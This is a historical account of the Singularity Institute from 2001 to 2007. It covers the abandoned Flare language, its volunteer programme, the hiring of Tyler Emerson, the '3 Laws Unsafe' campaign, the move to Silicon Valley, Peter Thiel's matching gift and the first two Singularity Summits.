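The volunteers' first big job was to create Flare, the programming language from Yudkowsky's plan. A seed AI would have to read and change its own program. Lisp, a language long popular with AI researchers, makes this easier by storing both programs and data as lists. Flare would store both as XML, a format that puts each piece of information between labelled tags. Programmers can add new tags to XML without breaking what is already there, so the institute called Flare an "annotative" language. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) quotes Yudkowsky's hope that Flare would let the AI "introspect and tinker with its own source code".

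The Flare project had no money. On 16 July 2001 Yudkowsky (2001), in *PROJ*, told the Extropians that a programmer in Atlanta was interested in leading it as a part-time volunteer. Other well-qualified people could still apply to be "the Larry Wall of Flare", a reference to the creator of the Perl language. But Yudkowsky admitted that living in Atlanta was a big advantage, because he would have less to write down if he could explain the design in person.

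He warned that the official launch might be some time away, but it came about a week later. Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *Fwd* that the board had chosen Dmitriy Myshkin as leader. Myshkin was probably the programmer from Atlanta, since a week left little time to consider anyone else.

In its overview of the Flare project, the Singularity Institute (2001) stated that Myshkin answered only to the board. But Yudkowsky, who was writing the specifications, was almost certainly one of the three directors, so Myshkin had less independence than this suggests. The project's website listed five people: Myshkin as project manager, Yudkowsky for specifications and architecture, Mike Li as senior architect, and Michael Baj and Richard Walker as software engineers.

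The team hoped to write its first line of code in late August. It put the project on SourceForge, the site that Reason had recommended to Yudkowsky earlier in July, and the company ePoet.com donated the domain flare.org. But the institute already doubted that Flare would be ready in time. If it began coding the AI first, "as seems likely", it would probably write imitation Flare programs in Python, an existing language, and switch to Flare later.

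The institute cancelled Flare before it became a usable language. By 2005 the institute was tentatively planning to write its AI in C++ or Java, according to *Yudkowsky*, a surviving Wikipedia text.

The Wikipedia editors blamed the institute's poor grasp of AI theory. The lack of money and the small team must also have mattered, although small teams have produced successful languages, and Wall began Perl alone. But Wall needed Perl for his own job, while Flare's volunteers were working for an AI project that had not started, and their sponsor expected to manage without the language at first.

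### A coordinator, a list and a weekly meeting

In the summer of 2002 the institute was still finding volunteers by asking for individual favours. On 28 August Yudkowsky (2002) asked in *Anyone going to Worldcon?* whether any of the Extropians would hand out a few hundred flyers at that year's World Science Fiction Convention in San Jose. The audience was well suited to the institute, since the guest of honour was Vernor Vinge, the novelist who had popularised the idea of the Singularity. Yudkowsky wrote that the idea of handing out flyers had come to him "far too late and at the last minute", and offered to pay for the printing himself if necessary.

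Nine days later, on 6 September, the institute appointed Christian Rovner as volunteer coordinator, according to Timelines. It relaunched its website on 1 October and announced an email list for volunteers six days later. The new site let newcomers learn the basics without taking up Yudkowsky's time. He told the Extropians that it had a list of common questions and 12 short introductory articles on subjects such as nanotechnology, activism and AI theory.

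The 2005 Wikipedia article describes Rovner as a "full-time" coordinator, but he was almost certainly unpaid. The same article calls Emerson, who arrived in 2004, the institute's second full-time employee, and Yudkowsky was the first. Emerson thanked Rovner as a volunteer that spring.

By then the volunteers met online every Sunday at 7 p.m. Eastern time, in a chat room that people could enter from a web browser. *The SIAI Voice* described each meeting as being about "planning and action" (Emerson, 2004). The institute also published a list of jobs that needed doing and a list of what volunteers had contributed. The second list gave volunteers some credit, which was one of the few rewards the institute could afford.

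The Sunday meeting was for people who had agreed to do something. The SL4 mailing list had a separate chat room for friendly conversation, which was open to anyone at all times and usually held a dozen or more people.

Emerson named nine people who had helped in March and April 2004: Michael Roy Ames, Joshua Amy, Michael Anissimov, Manny Halos, Nick Hay, Shilpa Kukunooru, Tommy McCabe, Tyrone Pow and Rovner. He praised Rovner most, for making "tangible progress each week for eight weeks", which suggests the others worked less regularly. None of the nine had been on the Flare team. Myshkin, Li, Baj and Walker bring the number of volunteers named over about three years to 13, though there were surely others.

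None of the nine appears among the named donors for the same two months. This could be chance over such a short period, but it suggests that the institute's volunteers had little money to give and that its donors had little time. If so, the volunteer programme brought in help that fundraising would have missed.

Volunteer help was probably unreliable. Years later, someone who worked for the institute and wrote *Useful Things Volunteers Can Do Right Now* gave up assigning tasks to individual volunteers because so few did what they had agreed to do. Yudkowsky had predicted that coordinating volunteers would take too much time. He may well have learned this in the institute's early years, when he posted many of the requests for help himself.

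### Finding an executive director

Even with its volunteers, the institute had no executive director and too few very able programmers, as Yudkowsky said in a message to SL4 on 30 April 2003. He hoped to attract programmers by writing a book on the theory and practice of rationality, according to Timelines.

The book was a slow way to recruit anyone. Timelines presumes that it became the Sequences, the long series of blog posts that Yudkowsky finished in April 2009, six years after the message. Writing the book would also take him away from the theory of Friendly AI, which nobody else at the institute was being paid to develop. An executive director could relieve him of other work much sooner. Since writing his plan, Yudkowsky had wanted someone else to do the telephoning, fundraising and recruiting, but the institute took another ten months to find that person.

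Emerson came from the small world of Singularity conferences, where he had worked with John Smart to organise the first Accelerating Change Conference, a yearly meeting at Stanford University on the effects of fast technological progress. The institute was now hiring someone with conference experience, which it had decided it did not need in 2000, when its founders were happy to leave conferences to Smart.

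Emerson wrote in the bulletin that the institute announced his appointment on 4 March 2004, while the 2005 Wikipedia text dates his hiring to 11 March. Both may be right, if he began work a week after the announcement. Emerson's date for the announcement is the safer one, because he was writing about his own job less than three months later.

His duties were to guide the institute and build "a larger and more cohesive community" with the resources to develop Friendly AI. He listed his specialities as nonprofit management, marketing, fundraising, leadership and planning, and did not mention AI research. His pay is unknown but was probably low, because the institute received only about $9,000 in donations in his first two months and reserved the money from that year's challenge grant for Yudkowsky.

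Most of Emerson's first changes were to how the institute talked to its supporters. His bulletin first appeared on 18 May and was to come out every other month. The first issue had 16 short items, including the list of donors, an update on the AI project, a question for Yudkowsky and a statement of support from Anders Sandberg, science director of the think tank Eudoxa. Emerson asked everyone who agreed with the institute's aims to donate regularly, whatever the amount, and revised the donations page so that people could give monthly or yearly. New web pages invited readers to volunteer, send feedback and tell their friends.

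The bulletin's schedule was probably too ambitious. In December 2004 the institute began a quarterly newsletter under a different name, the *Singularity Update*.

Emerson also arranged for the institute to appear alongside better-known names by sponsoring TransVision 2004, the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference, held in Toronto that August. Two of the advertised speakers, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey, joined the institute's new advisory board before the end of the year.

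The best outside judgement of Emerson's work comes from Fight Aging!, a blog about extending healthy life. In *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, written in spring 2006, the blogger called the institute's change since Emerson took over "quite impressive", from a "force-of-will personal venture" to a professional advocacy group. The blogger, who wrote as Reason, may have been the Extropian of the same name who had urged Yudkowsky to try open source in 2001. Emerson wrote in to say that he did not deserve sole credit for winning over the institute's new patron, Peter Thiel, who had been especially impressed by Yudkowsky's work. The blogger was probably right about the institute's public face, which an outsider could see, but its research still depended on Yudkowsky.

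### The "I, Robot" campaign

Emerson's first big project for volunteers was a website about the film *I, Robot*, which was due in American cinemas on 16 July 2004. The film took its title from a book of stories by Isaac Asimov, whose robots obey three laws. They must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless that would break the first law, and must protect themselves unless that would break either of the others. The institute thought that many people took the laws seriously as a way to make AI safe, and that the film was a chance to persuade them otherwise.

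The Institute began looking for volunteers about two months before the film's release. Its appeal, which a blogger reposted on 10 May as *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), presented the campaign as a continuation of Asimov's work, since his stories had often explored how the laws could fail. In the bulletin, Emerson asked for designers to build the site as a blog, writers to supply articles, and promoters to help it rank highly in searches for the film.

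The site opened on 14 July, two days before the film's release, according to the 2005 Wikipedia text. The next day Emerson promised articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog, a newsletter and a reading list in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (2004). He did not say how many volunteers had worked on the site, and named only himself and Anissimov.

He also contrasted the laws with the institute's "detailed approach", which used "advanced technical research" to create a humane mind. This description was generous, since he had told supporters two months earlier that the theory behind the approach still needed a great deal of work. The institute could explain on the site why three short rules were a poor way to control an AI, but it had no finished alternative.

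The campaign attracted attention, as intended. Boing Boing (2004), a popular blog, ran Emerson's notice about the site on the day of the film's release. The Wikipedia editors called the site a success and said it was "discussed widely" and linked from Slashdot, a news site read by many programmers. Robotics researchers later mentioned it as an attempt to correct the public's expectations after the film. The editors gave no visitor figures, and it is unclear how many visitors became donors or volunteers. The appeal for Yudkowsky's fellowship began the same month, so the publicity may have helped it.

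The campaign suited volunteers much better than Flare had. A designer, a writer and a promoter could each work without knowing the others' jobs in detail, and the site could open even if one article never arrived. Flare's volunteers had to agree on the design of a whole language before any part of it would be useful. The film's release also set a deadline the institute could not postpone, while Flare's only deadline was one its volunteers had set themselves.

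### Anissimov and the Canadian branch

A few volunteers took on much more than a single task. Michael Anissimov had been active for about two years when the institute made him advocacy director on 7 April 2004. He had already represented it at the TransVision 2003 conference at Yale University, where he spoke about accelerating progress and the possible consequences of smarter-than-human intelligence. His new role was to speak at conferences, contact people and groups who might be sympathetic, and write for a wider audience. He had been doing much of this before, but the title made it official and gave him some standing with strangers.

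The 2005 Wikipedia article describes the post as formal and part-time but doesn't mention pay. According to the article, he moved to Santa Clara, California, in August 2005 and the institute hired him full-time. The surviving copy dates from 1 November 2005, less than three months after the move, so the editors are unlikely to have misremembered it.

It is less certain that he stayed, because Timelines says the institute hired him as media director in early 2009 without saying whether he had left and returned or only changed jobs. Either way, the institute had tested him for two years at no cost before giving him a title, and for more than another year before hiring him full-time. This was a sensible way to choose staff, since the institute could not have afforded many hiring mistakes, but it favoured people who could afford to work for nothing.

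Michael Roy Ames, another of the nine volunteers Emerson thanked, set up the Canadian branch. It existed by 15 July 2004, when Emerson's press release mentioned branches in both countries, and the Canada Revenue Agency had recognised it as a charity by November 2005. It was probably the most lasting thing any one volunteer made for the institute in these years. Canadian law limited its use, because a Canadian charity could not simply pass its money to a foreign one but had to keep control of how the money was spent. Neither Emerson nor Wikipedia reported how much the branch raised.

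### Programmers for a project that could not start

By May 2004 the institute had a manager and an advocate, but it was still looking for the programmers Yudkowsky had asked for a year earlier. In the bulletin, Emerson called the search a top priority. The institute wanted people who knew both software engineering and cognitive science and who already believed in its mission. The team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky.

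The other was probably Michael Wilson, a British software engineer. On 1 June, two weeks after the bulletin, the institute announced him as an associate researcher, which made him its second official researcher. A Michael Wilson, possibly the same man, had given the institute $200 that spring.

At the same time the institute published *Becoming a Seed AI Programmer*, a kind of job description. It set the standard extremely high, partly to discourage the many people who thought the problem was easy. The institute found that this also kept more than one capable person from getting in touch, because they doubted they were good enough.

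Even a full team could not have begun to build the AI, because the institute's policy was not to start any project that might threaten humanity's survival until someone had proved that the overall result would be "a positive one for all of humanity". Emerson reported that the AI's design was close to completion but that the theory of how to make it friendly was not.

This was a big change from 2000, when Yudkowsky had been in a hurry to finish a seed AI. The institute had now set itself a standard of proof that few engineering projects could meet.

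The policy made it harder for the institute to use the help it could find. Emerson offered suitable recruits the chance to start at once, part-time or full-time, but they had no program to write and could only study or help with the theory. Yudkowsky was still changing the theory quickly. That same May he wrote *Collective Volition*, a new account of what a Friendly AI should aim for, and joked that its contents "should not become dreadfully obsolete until late June". An outside programmer would have struggled to keep up, let alone check his reasoning.

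The institute was also slow to explain the new policy to the public. In the comments on the 2006 post at Fight Aging!, a reader called Kip asked why an organisation that feared the Singularity was working so hard to bring it about. Emerson replied that Kip had misunderstood, and that the institute wanted to find out whether Friendly AI was possible and would build one only if the research showed that it was. Kip then quoted a page on the institute's website about why the Singularity was worth working towards, which still gave the institute's mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity".

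Emerson conceded that the page had given Kip the wrong impression and that some of the site was four or five years out of date. He hoped to update it after the coming summit and some new hires, but only if that was the best use of staff time.

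## Moving from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, 2005

By the start of 2005 the institute had an executive director and an advocacy director, but still lacked programmers and a rich patron. Since his first plan, Yudkowsky had expected to find most of the early money in Silicon Valley, though he lived in Atlanta. The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005, according to Timelines.

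### Who moved, and when

The institute had very little to move. Emerson went to Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky to neighbouring Santa Clara, both in Silicon Valley, according to *Yudkowsky*, the 2005 Wikipedia article. The article describes the institute as "primarily existing as an online entity" and mentions no office. The two men almost certainly worked from home, and probably rented, since the institute could not have paid either of them enough to buy a house there.

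Emerson may have been working from a different location by the following spring. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) shared a press release that listed Emerson's telephone number with the area code for Palo Alto, not Sunnyvale, though it could have been a mobile number.

The institute was still mixing homes and workplaces six years later. In February 2011 it told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it was thinking about upgrading its "living/working facilities". A would-be visitor who asked for the address in *Where in the world is the SIAI house?* believed that the institute's visiting fellows, who came for temporary stays, had used a house in Santa Clara.

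The month of the move is more certain than the day. The date of 2 February comes from a notice on the institute's news page, which the AI Alignment Forum's wiki page *The SF Bay Area* reproduces from a copy archived in February 2006. In it the institute announced that Emerson and Anissimov were in the Bay Area, along with Yudkowsky "(since February)". Nobody would have written "since February" on 2 February, so the notice was probably written or revised later.

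A later revision of the notice would also explain why it includes Anissimov, who, according to Wikipedia, moved to Santa Clara only in August 2005. He may instead have already lived elsewhere in the Bay Area. The words "since February" seem to apply only to Yudkowsky, so Emerson may also have arrived before him. In that case, the institute's relocation consisted mostly of Yudkowsky's move.

Neither account mentions Brian or Sabine Atkins moving. If they stayed in Georgia, the staff now lived across the country from the couple who had governed the institute with Yudkowsky. This may not have caused much trouble, since he had always expected the board to meet online. The institute could also remain a Georgia corporation, because a charity formed in one state can register to work in another.

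### Donors, colleagues and conferences

The institute said it moved to "stay in better contact with donors" and to find team members and other collaborators. Wikipedia gives only the first reason, and adds that "dozens of SIAI donors and supporters" lived in the area. Most of these were probably supporters who gave little or nothing, since Emerson had thanked only nine donors worldwide for gifts in March and April 2004.

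The institute's oldest tie to the region was the Foresight Institute, whose supporters met in Palo Alto. In May 2000, before the institute existed, Yudkowsky "rushed out" a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* in time for one of these meetings, according to Timelines. He returned in 2003 to give a talk called "Foundations of Order", in which he described seed AI as a new source of order, distinct from biological evolution. In October 2004 Christine Peterson, Foresight's vice president of policy, became one of the first two members of the institute's advisory board.

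The other tie was the Accelerating Change conference at Stanford, which Emerson had helped to start. The organisers of the 2005 conference expected more than 40 speakers and 350 attendees, and machine intelligence was one of its main subjects. Accelerating Times (2005), their newsletter, offered readers tickets at $300. Anyone coming from Atlanta would also have had to pay for a flight and several nights in a hotel. The expense was an obstacle for Yudkowsky, who had warned in 2002 that he would probably have to give up conferences if he had to live on $24,000 a year.

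In 2005 the institute also gave a presentation at Stanford on AI and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. It had published guidelines on Friendly AI in June 2001, although some accounts date its concern with existential risk from the move.

### Staying, working online or moving

Atlanta had never had much to do with the institute's work. When Yudkowsky arrived there from Chicago in June 2000, another member of the Extropians list asked how the city would change him. He answered that a driver could teleport between the two cities' highways without noticing, "at least until your hubcaps melted".

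His best reason for living in Atlanta was probably the Atkinses, who had paid him and housed him for free. After they withdrew their support in November 2002, he had to budget for rent wherever he lived. He lost another reason when the institute cancelled Flare, since the programmer he had wanted to lead it lived in Atlanta. By 2005 the main arguments for staying were that the city was cheaper than Silicon Valley and that moving costs money. Both mattered because the institute had about $32,450 in the bank at the end of 2004.

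The institute could also have let everyone live where they liked and worked entirely online. This would have cost nothing, and it already dealt with its volunteers and donors that way. The advisers it recruited in late 2004 included Nick Bostrom in Oxford and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor based near Boston. Since famous people were willing to be associated with a charity run from Atlanta, rich people might have been willing to fund one.

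Yudkowsky had rejected open source partly because he thought building an AI needed a close-knit team. If the programmers had to be in one place, it made sense to choose Silicon Valley, which had more programmers than anywhere else.

This argument was weak in 2005 because the institute still had to finish a theory before anyone could write a program, and a theorist can work almost anywhere. For the time being, the case for moving depended on donors.

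Yudkowsky's original plan called for opening offices in Silicon Valley in the last of four stages, when the institute would have at least $100 million. The institute moved there with roughly $33,000 in the bank, which was possible only because it went without offices.

### What it cost to live there

Neither the institute's notice nor the Wikipedia text gives the cost of the move or staff rents in 2005. The closest thing to an estimate is what Yudkowsky told LessWrong readers of an early draft of Reinhart's review, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011). He said that his salary went on a large air-conditioned home and healthy food for two people, that he was not saving for retirement, and that the Bay Area was "generally speaking, expensive".

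One reader then compared Yudkowsky's budget with his own. The reader and his wife spent about $35,000 a year, and he calculated that Yudkowsky had about $50,000 after tax. He attributed the $15,000 difference to rent, which was apparently twice as high in Redwood City, another Silicon Valley town, as where the reader lived. The calculation is shaky because Yudkowsky thought a payroll error had inflated the pay figure it started from, and the reader guessed how much of that figure was salary. It also describes a couple's costs several years after the move.

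Still, an extra $15,000 a year would have been more than half of Yudkowsky's old fellowship. If Emerson had also needed an extra $15,000, the two of them would have used up nearly all of the institute's savings in a year.

The institute later compensated some people with housing. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Anna offered visitors room and board, and airfare if they needed it, but no other stipend. The Atkinses had kept Yudkowsky's costs down in much the same way.

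### The argument over Silicon Valley

In *SIAI*, the finished version of his review, Reinhart advised the institute to "consider relocating to a cheaper part of the planet". He expected research fellows to work for less than the market rate, or for nothing, and thought they should live where their money went further. He also worried about the cost of recruiting more of them, and noted that the institute's reserves would not cover a year's work.

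Readers of the draft argued about the same question at greater length. One critic, apparently the user V_V, saw no compelling reason for the institute to be in one of the most expensive areas in the world. He wrote that it did not develop software or do computer science research, that it mostly produced philosophical essays and papers, and that most of its staff were not computing professionals. He argued that it could hold its yearly conference in Silicon Valley without being based there, and that the few large donors who supplied most of its money would probably keep giving if it left.

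Another reader replied that the Bay Area had more potential donors, critics and employees than anywhere else. He wrote that donors to every charity like to meet the people in charge and "look them in the eyes", and he suspected that the institute would never have won Peter Thiel's support from Atlanta. He thought that leaving to save on salaries would be a major mistake, because the institute might lose Thiel and would struggle to replace him.

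His best evidence was the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, which had moved from Florida to San Francisco a few years earlier. He had disliked the move because of its cost, and had since stopped donating because he thought the foundation wasted money. But he conceded that within a year or two of moving, it began to receive gifts and grants worth millions of dollars. His account is more persuasive than most in the thread because he had no wish to see the move succeed. It is weaker evidence about the institute, because Wikipedia was already one of the best-known websites in the world and might have attracted the money anyway.

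The critic answered that Thiel knew how to use the internet and could afford to fly. He cited Facebook, in which Thiel was an early investor, as a company that had stayed in Massachusetts until 2011. In fact, Facebook's founders went to Palo Alto in the summer of 2004, when Thiel invested, so the example supports the other side.

The critic's point about the staff was stronger. His description fits the institute in 2011 better than in 2005, when it still hoped to hire programmers, but that hope was one of its two reasons for moving. If it employed few programmers by 2011, it was paying Silicon Valley prices while making little use of the local workforce.

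Reinhart's advice does not fit well with his own findings. He had expected to find many small donors, but found that Thiel and a few others supplied most of the income. A charity that depends on a few rich donors has much more to lose by moving away from them than one with thousands of small donors, which can operate almost anywhere.

### The move and Thiel's gift

Thiel's offer to match donations opened on 20 December 2005, ten and a half months after the move, and he joined the advisory board in February 2006. This timing is consistent with the claim that the institute won his support by moving, and it rules out the possibility that the institute moved to spend his matching gift.

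This does not prove that Thiel would have ignored a charity in Atlanta. Shortly before he gave, the institute had also hired Emerson, in March 2004, and formed an advisory board, that October. Either change could have made it look more serious to an investor. When Emerson explained Thiel's interest to Fight Aging! in 2006, he did not mention where anyone lived, but he was writing to share out the credit and had no particular reason to mention it.

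Edwin Evans gave $7,000 while Yudkowsky was still in Atlanta, so the institute could evidently attract a generous supporter from there. But his gift was far smaller than the $100,000 that Thiel offered.

The move could have been worth the money even if it only made donations more likely. If it cost the institute $30,000 in the first year, using the reader's rough figure for both Yudkowsky and Emerson, it would have paid for itself by raising the chance of Thiel's $100,000 gift by 30 percentage points. Counting his later gifts, a smaller increase would have been enough. Meeting donors in person could plausibly have made that much difference, especially for a charity with few published results to show them.

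Other organisations later moved to the Bay Area too. GiveWell moved from New York to San Francisco in 2013, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours came in 2016, according to the AI Alignment Forum. 80,000 Hours left for Britain in 2019.

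## Winning Peter Thiel's support and launching the Singularity Summit, 2005–2008

The institute recruited well-known advisers before it found a rich patron. In October 2004, while Yudkowsky was still in Atlanta, it formed an advisory board with two members, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute. Ray Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey joined before the end of the year.

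Advisers had no vote and cost nothing, but they gave strangers a reason to take the institute seriously. Yudkowsky, who had no degree and few publications, found that hard to do alone. A donor who had never heard of him might have read one of Kurzweil's books, and could assume that Kurzweil had looked at the institute and was willing to be associated with it. Emerson was using Kurzweil's name even before there was a board, quoting him in the institute's first bulletin in May 2004.

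The four were not quite outsiders, though. Peterson's organisation had given Yudkowsky a platform for years, and Bostrom and de Grey had spoken at the transhumanist conference the institute sponsored that August. None of them did academic research in AI, so their names would have been more impressive to people who already followed futurism than to computer scientists.

### A signed book for $200

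Kurzweil was the first adviser to help raise money. On 30 August 2005, in *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near*, Emerson (2005) offered an advance signed copy of Kurzweil's new book to anyone who gave the institute $200 or more. Donors who pledged at least $30 a month would also get the book as soon as it was available, although at $30 a month they would need seven payments to reach $200.

Kurzweil promised to add $200 for each of the first five donors, up to $1,000. Together with the five gifts, that would have come to $2,000, or one month of Yudkowsky's old fellowship. The publicity was probably worth more. Emerson filled much of the appeal with praise for the book, starting with a quotation from Bill Gates, whom Yudkowsky had used in 2002 as an example of someone supporters could not realistically reach. Gates was endorsing Kurzweil, not the institute, but a hurried reader might have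 missed the difference.

The partnership had a drawback. Kurzweil used "the Singularity" more broadly than the institute did, to mean a coming period of technological change so fast that it would transform human life. Anyone who came to the institute through his book would have his forecasts in mind and might not see why a charity needed to do anything about them.

### Thiel's matching gift

Peter Thiel was much richer than any of the institute's earlier donors. He had cofounded the payments company PayPal, which eBay bought for $1.5 billion in 2002, and had made the first outside investment in Facebook. He now ran a San Francisco hedge fund, Clarium Capital.

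On 20 December 2005 the institute opened a fundraiser in which Thiel would match gifts up to a total of $100,000. It closed on 19 February 2006 with the full amount matched, according to Timelines. The institute therefore raised $200,000 in two months, enough to pay for more than eight years of the old fellowship. Thiel had joined the advisory board six days before the fundraiser closed.

The gift is well documented, but mostly by the institute and its friends. When Brandon Reinhart compiled a list of large donors for *SIAI*, he found most of the older gifts in a later tax return, but had to get Thiel's 2006 donation from the institute itself.

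Under the matching terms, the institute had to raise another $100,000, nearly three times the reported total of its 2004 appeal. The additional gifts also helped protect its status as a public charity.

The institute planned to use the money to hire more full-time staff, add a second full-time research fellow and organise a conference at Stanford, according to *Singularity Institute*. Some of the money probably went on higher pay, since Reinhart found that officers' compensation rose sharply in 2006, when donations also jumped.

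The institute reported starting 2006 with $95,105, almost three times its balance at the end of 2004, though early gifts to the fundraiser may account for part of the increase. Its 2005 tax return had implied a balance of $165,284. Reinhart concluded that no money was missing and that the $70,179 difference arose because the institute had left some programme costs out of one part of that return.

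### Why Thiel became involved

In April 2006, the blog Fight Aging! praised Emerson's management and treated Thiel's support as its high point. It said the "cachet" this would bring among the rich could not be overstated, since Thiel had a reputation for knowing what to invest in. Emerson replied that the institute's vision and Yudkowsky's work deserved more of the credit.

Emerson had good reasons to be modest, since letting a blogger credit him with winning Thiel's support might have annoyed both Thiel and Emerson's only well-known colleague. But he was also in a position to know, and Thiel later gave a similar account. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Thiel said he had known from a young age that he wanted to be an entrepreneur and that, once he learned of the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world", The New Atlantis reported. The moderator had asked the panel when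 they first realised they wanted to change the world, which invited a grand answer. Still, both Thiel and Emerson emphasised the ideas, and neither credited the management.

In his talk at the 2007 Summit, Thiel argued that the future could go extraordinarily well or extraordinarily badly, and that people underestimated both possibilities. This was close to Yudkowsky's view, and an investor used to betting on rare events would have found it easy to understand.

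The "work" that impressed Thiel must have been writing, since the institute had no AI to show him. Ideas alone had not won it a rich patron in 2002, but by December 2005 it could offer Thiel a campaign with a limit, a closing date and a list of planned purchases. Yudkowsky probably made Thiel want to help, and Emerson gave him a practical way to do so.

Thiel gave again in 2007, and he or his foundation continued to support the institute until 2015. He also gave his time and sometimes lent his house. The second Summit opened with a party at his San Francisco home for perhaps 100 guests from the technology world, according to Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. The Methuselah Foundation, a charity for research on ageing, was a larger cause for him. He pledged it $3.5 million, 35 times what he had first offered the institute.

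### Stanford, May 2006

The first Singularity Summit, a free one-day event, took place on Saturday 13 May 2006 in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium. Officially it was Stanford's event, hosted by the university's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches about language, information and intelligence in people and machines. According to the press release that Yudkowsky forwarded to SL4, the institute was one of six co-sponsors, along with Clarium, Kurzweil's website, a design studio, a biotechnology company and a student transhumanist group.

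When Fight Aging! called the institute the "principal driving force" behind the Summit, Emerson said that was only "partially accurate" and that the Symbolic Systems Program was the organiser. He had an obvious reason to stress the university's part, because a Stanford conference sounded more respectable than one put on by a small charity with a cause.

But the institute probably did much of the work. Its plans for the money from Thiel's fundraiser already included the conference, and the press release listed Emerson's telephone number for general enquiries. A commenter on *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), Yudkowsky's announcement of the third Summit, later wrote that the Stanford event had cost $110,000, all paid by the institute and the sponsors. Another commenter, who seemed to know the institute's affairs, corrected other details in that comment but not the sum.

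The advisory board now proved useful as a source of speakers. Kurzweil gave the keynote, Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risk, and Peterson asked how humanity could get through the Singularity safely. Thiel moderated with Emerson. Peterson apparently also wrote Foresight Institute's *Reserve now for Summit with Drexler, Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Thiel, Jurvetson, etc*, a post urging readers to book early. Of the five advisers known from that time, only de Grey was missing from the advertised programme.

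The other speakers included the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the novelist Cory Doctorow and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory. The organisers also arranged for Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, to appear from Maine as a life-size image. Seating was limited to about 1,800, according to michaelroyames (2006), *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, an online listing probably by Michael Roy Ames, the volunteer who had set up the Canadian branch. That figure is the hall's capacity, not a measure of attendance.

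Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, spoke straight after Kurzweil. He used his own cartoons to attack Kurzweil's prediction that people would copy human minds into computers, according to *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006), a blog post with photographs from the day.

Hofstadter strongly impressed at least one other blogger, who wrote in *Is the singularity near?* (2006) that Hofstadter's best point was the need for much more rigorous discussion. The blogger found Kurzweil's ideas interesting but wrote that he "can't see much 'science'" in them so far. He also liked Thrun's talk, which was mostly about a robotic car that had won a desert race and hardly touched on the Singularity.

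His review mentioned the institute only as a sponsor, in a list of links. One blogger cannot represent the whole audience, but he had come intending to write about the Summit, and he wrote nothing about Yudkowsky's talk or Friendly AI, the problem that the institute existed to solve.

Hofstadter was better publicity for the institute than another enthusiast would have been, because he was a sceptic who still thought the subject deserved study. He had said that scientists would be "hugely irresponsible" not to try to work out what was on humanity's horizon, and Emerson quoted this in the press release for the next Summit.

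### The wrong page

Five weeks before the Stanford event, the institute learned from Kip Werking's exchange with Emerson at Fight Aging! that visitors were getting the wrong message from an old page on its website. The page called for accelerating the Singularity.

Werking's broader complaint was that the institute's enthusiasm was in tension with its pessimism. He asked why, if the institute thought the Singularity was likely to be a disaster, it didn't try to delay it, "even for a day". Anissimov had told him that everyone at the institute was "horribly afraid" of a bad outcome, and that they spent much of their time arguing that a bad outcome was more likely than a good one.

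He himself gave the best defence of the institute, which was that a group that cared about safety might need to finish before a careless one did. He thought it was impossible to tell whether hurrying or delaying gave better odds. Emerson answered that somebody would probably build a self-improving AI eventually, so it made sense to study how to make one friendly. This was a good argument for safety research, but it did not justify the website's call for acceleration.

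The page did mention safety, saying that the projects that brought about the Singularity should proceed "in full awareness of the implications". But it also asked why the Singularity was "worth doing" and expressed hope for a movement as large as environmentalism, and it did not make any of this depend on first proving that an AI would be friendly.

In his August 2005 appeal, Emerson had himself directed potential donors to the same page for more about the institute's "charitable purpose". Eight months later, he told a critic that the page gave the wrong impression.

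Leaving the update until after the Summit made the mistake worse, because strangers were most likely to look the institute up in the weeks around the event. That week Yudkowsky told the San Francisco Chronicle that superintelligence could be "very, very good if we get it right" and equally bad otherwise, in a preview that the Center for Genetics and Society's *Smarter than thou?* reproduces. A reader who then visited the old page would have found a much more cheerful organisation. The institute could have quickly added a note at the top of one page without rewriting the whole site.

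### San Francisco, September 2007

The institute organised the second Summit itself, without a university. It took place on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco, with the theme "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity" and Thiel as master of ceremonies. Tickets cost $50, which covered both days, two lunches and a reception. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, posted to SL4, Emerson (2007) wrote that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars, and that the institute had kept the price low to attract a large audience.

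He announced 17 speakers, more of whom worked on AI than in the previous year. They included Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Kurzweil joined by video link.

The day before the 2007 Singularity Summit opened, *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence* (Abate, 2007) projected more than 700 attendees. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) put attendance at about 600, which is probably closer because Bailey, a science journalist, was there. Fox News' *Scientists Fear Day Computers Become Smarter Than Humans* said only that "hundreds" attended.

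At this Summit the institute explained how its ideas differed from Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky described three schools of thought, according to Bailey:

- Accelerationists, such as Kurzweil, expected information technology to keep improving exponentially until people merged with their machines.
- The "Event Horizon" school followed the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought that nobody could predict what would happen after the arrival of minds greater than human.
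- The "Intelligence Explosion" school followed the mathematician I. J. Good. If intelligence produces technology, and technology can then improve intelligence, each improvement makes the next one easier.

Yudkowsky said that the three ideas supported one another but that none required the others. This mattered for the institute because its plan for a seed AI relied on the third idea, which could be right even if Kurzweil's curves were wrong.

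Norvig disputed the curves the same weekend, pointing out that world economic output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6% a year over the past century and that life expectancy was not accelerating either. Kurzweil replied that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that economic statistics did not account for how much products had improved.

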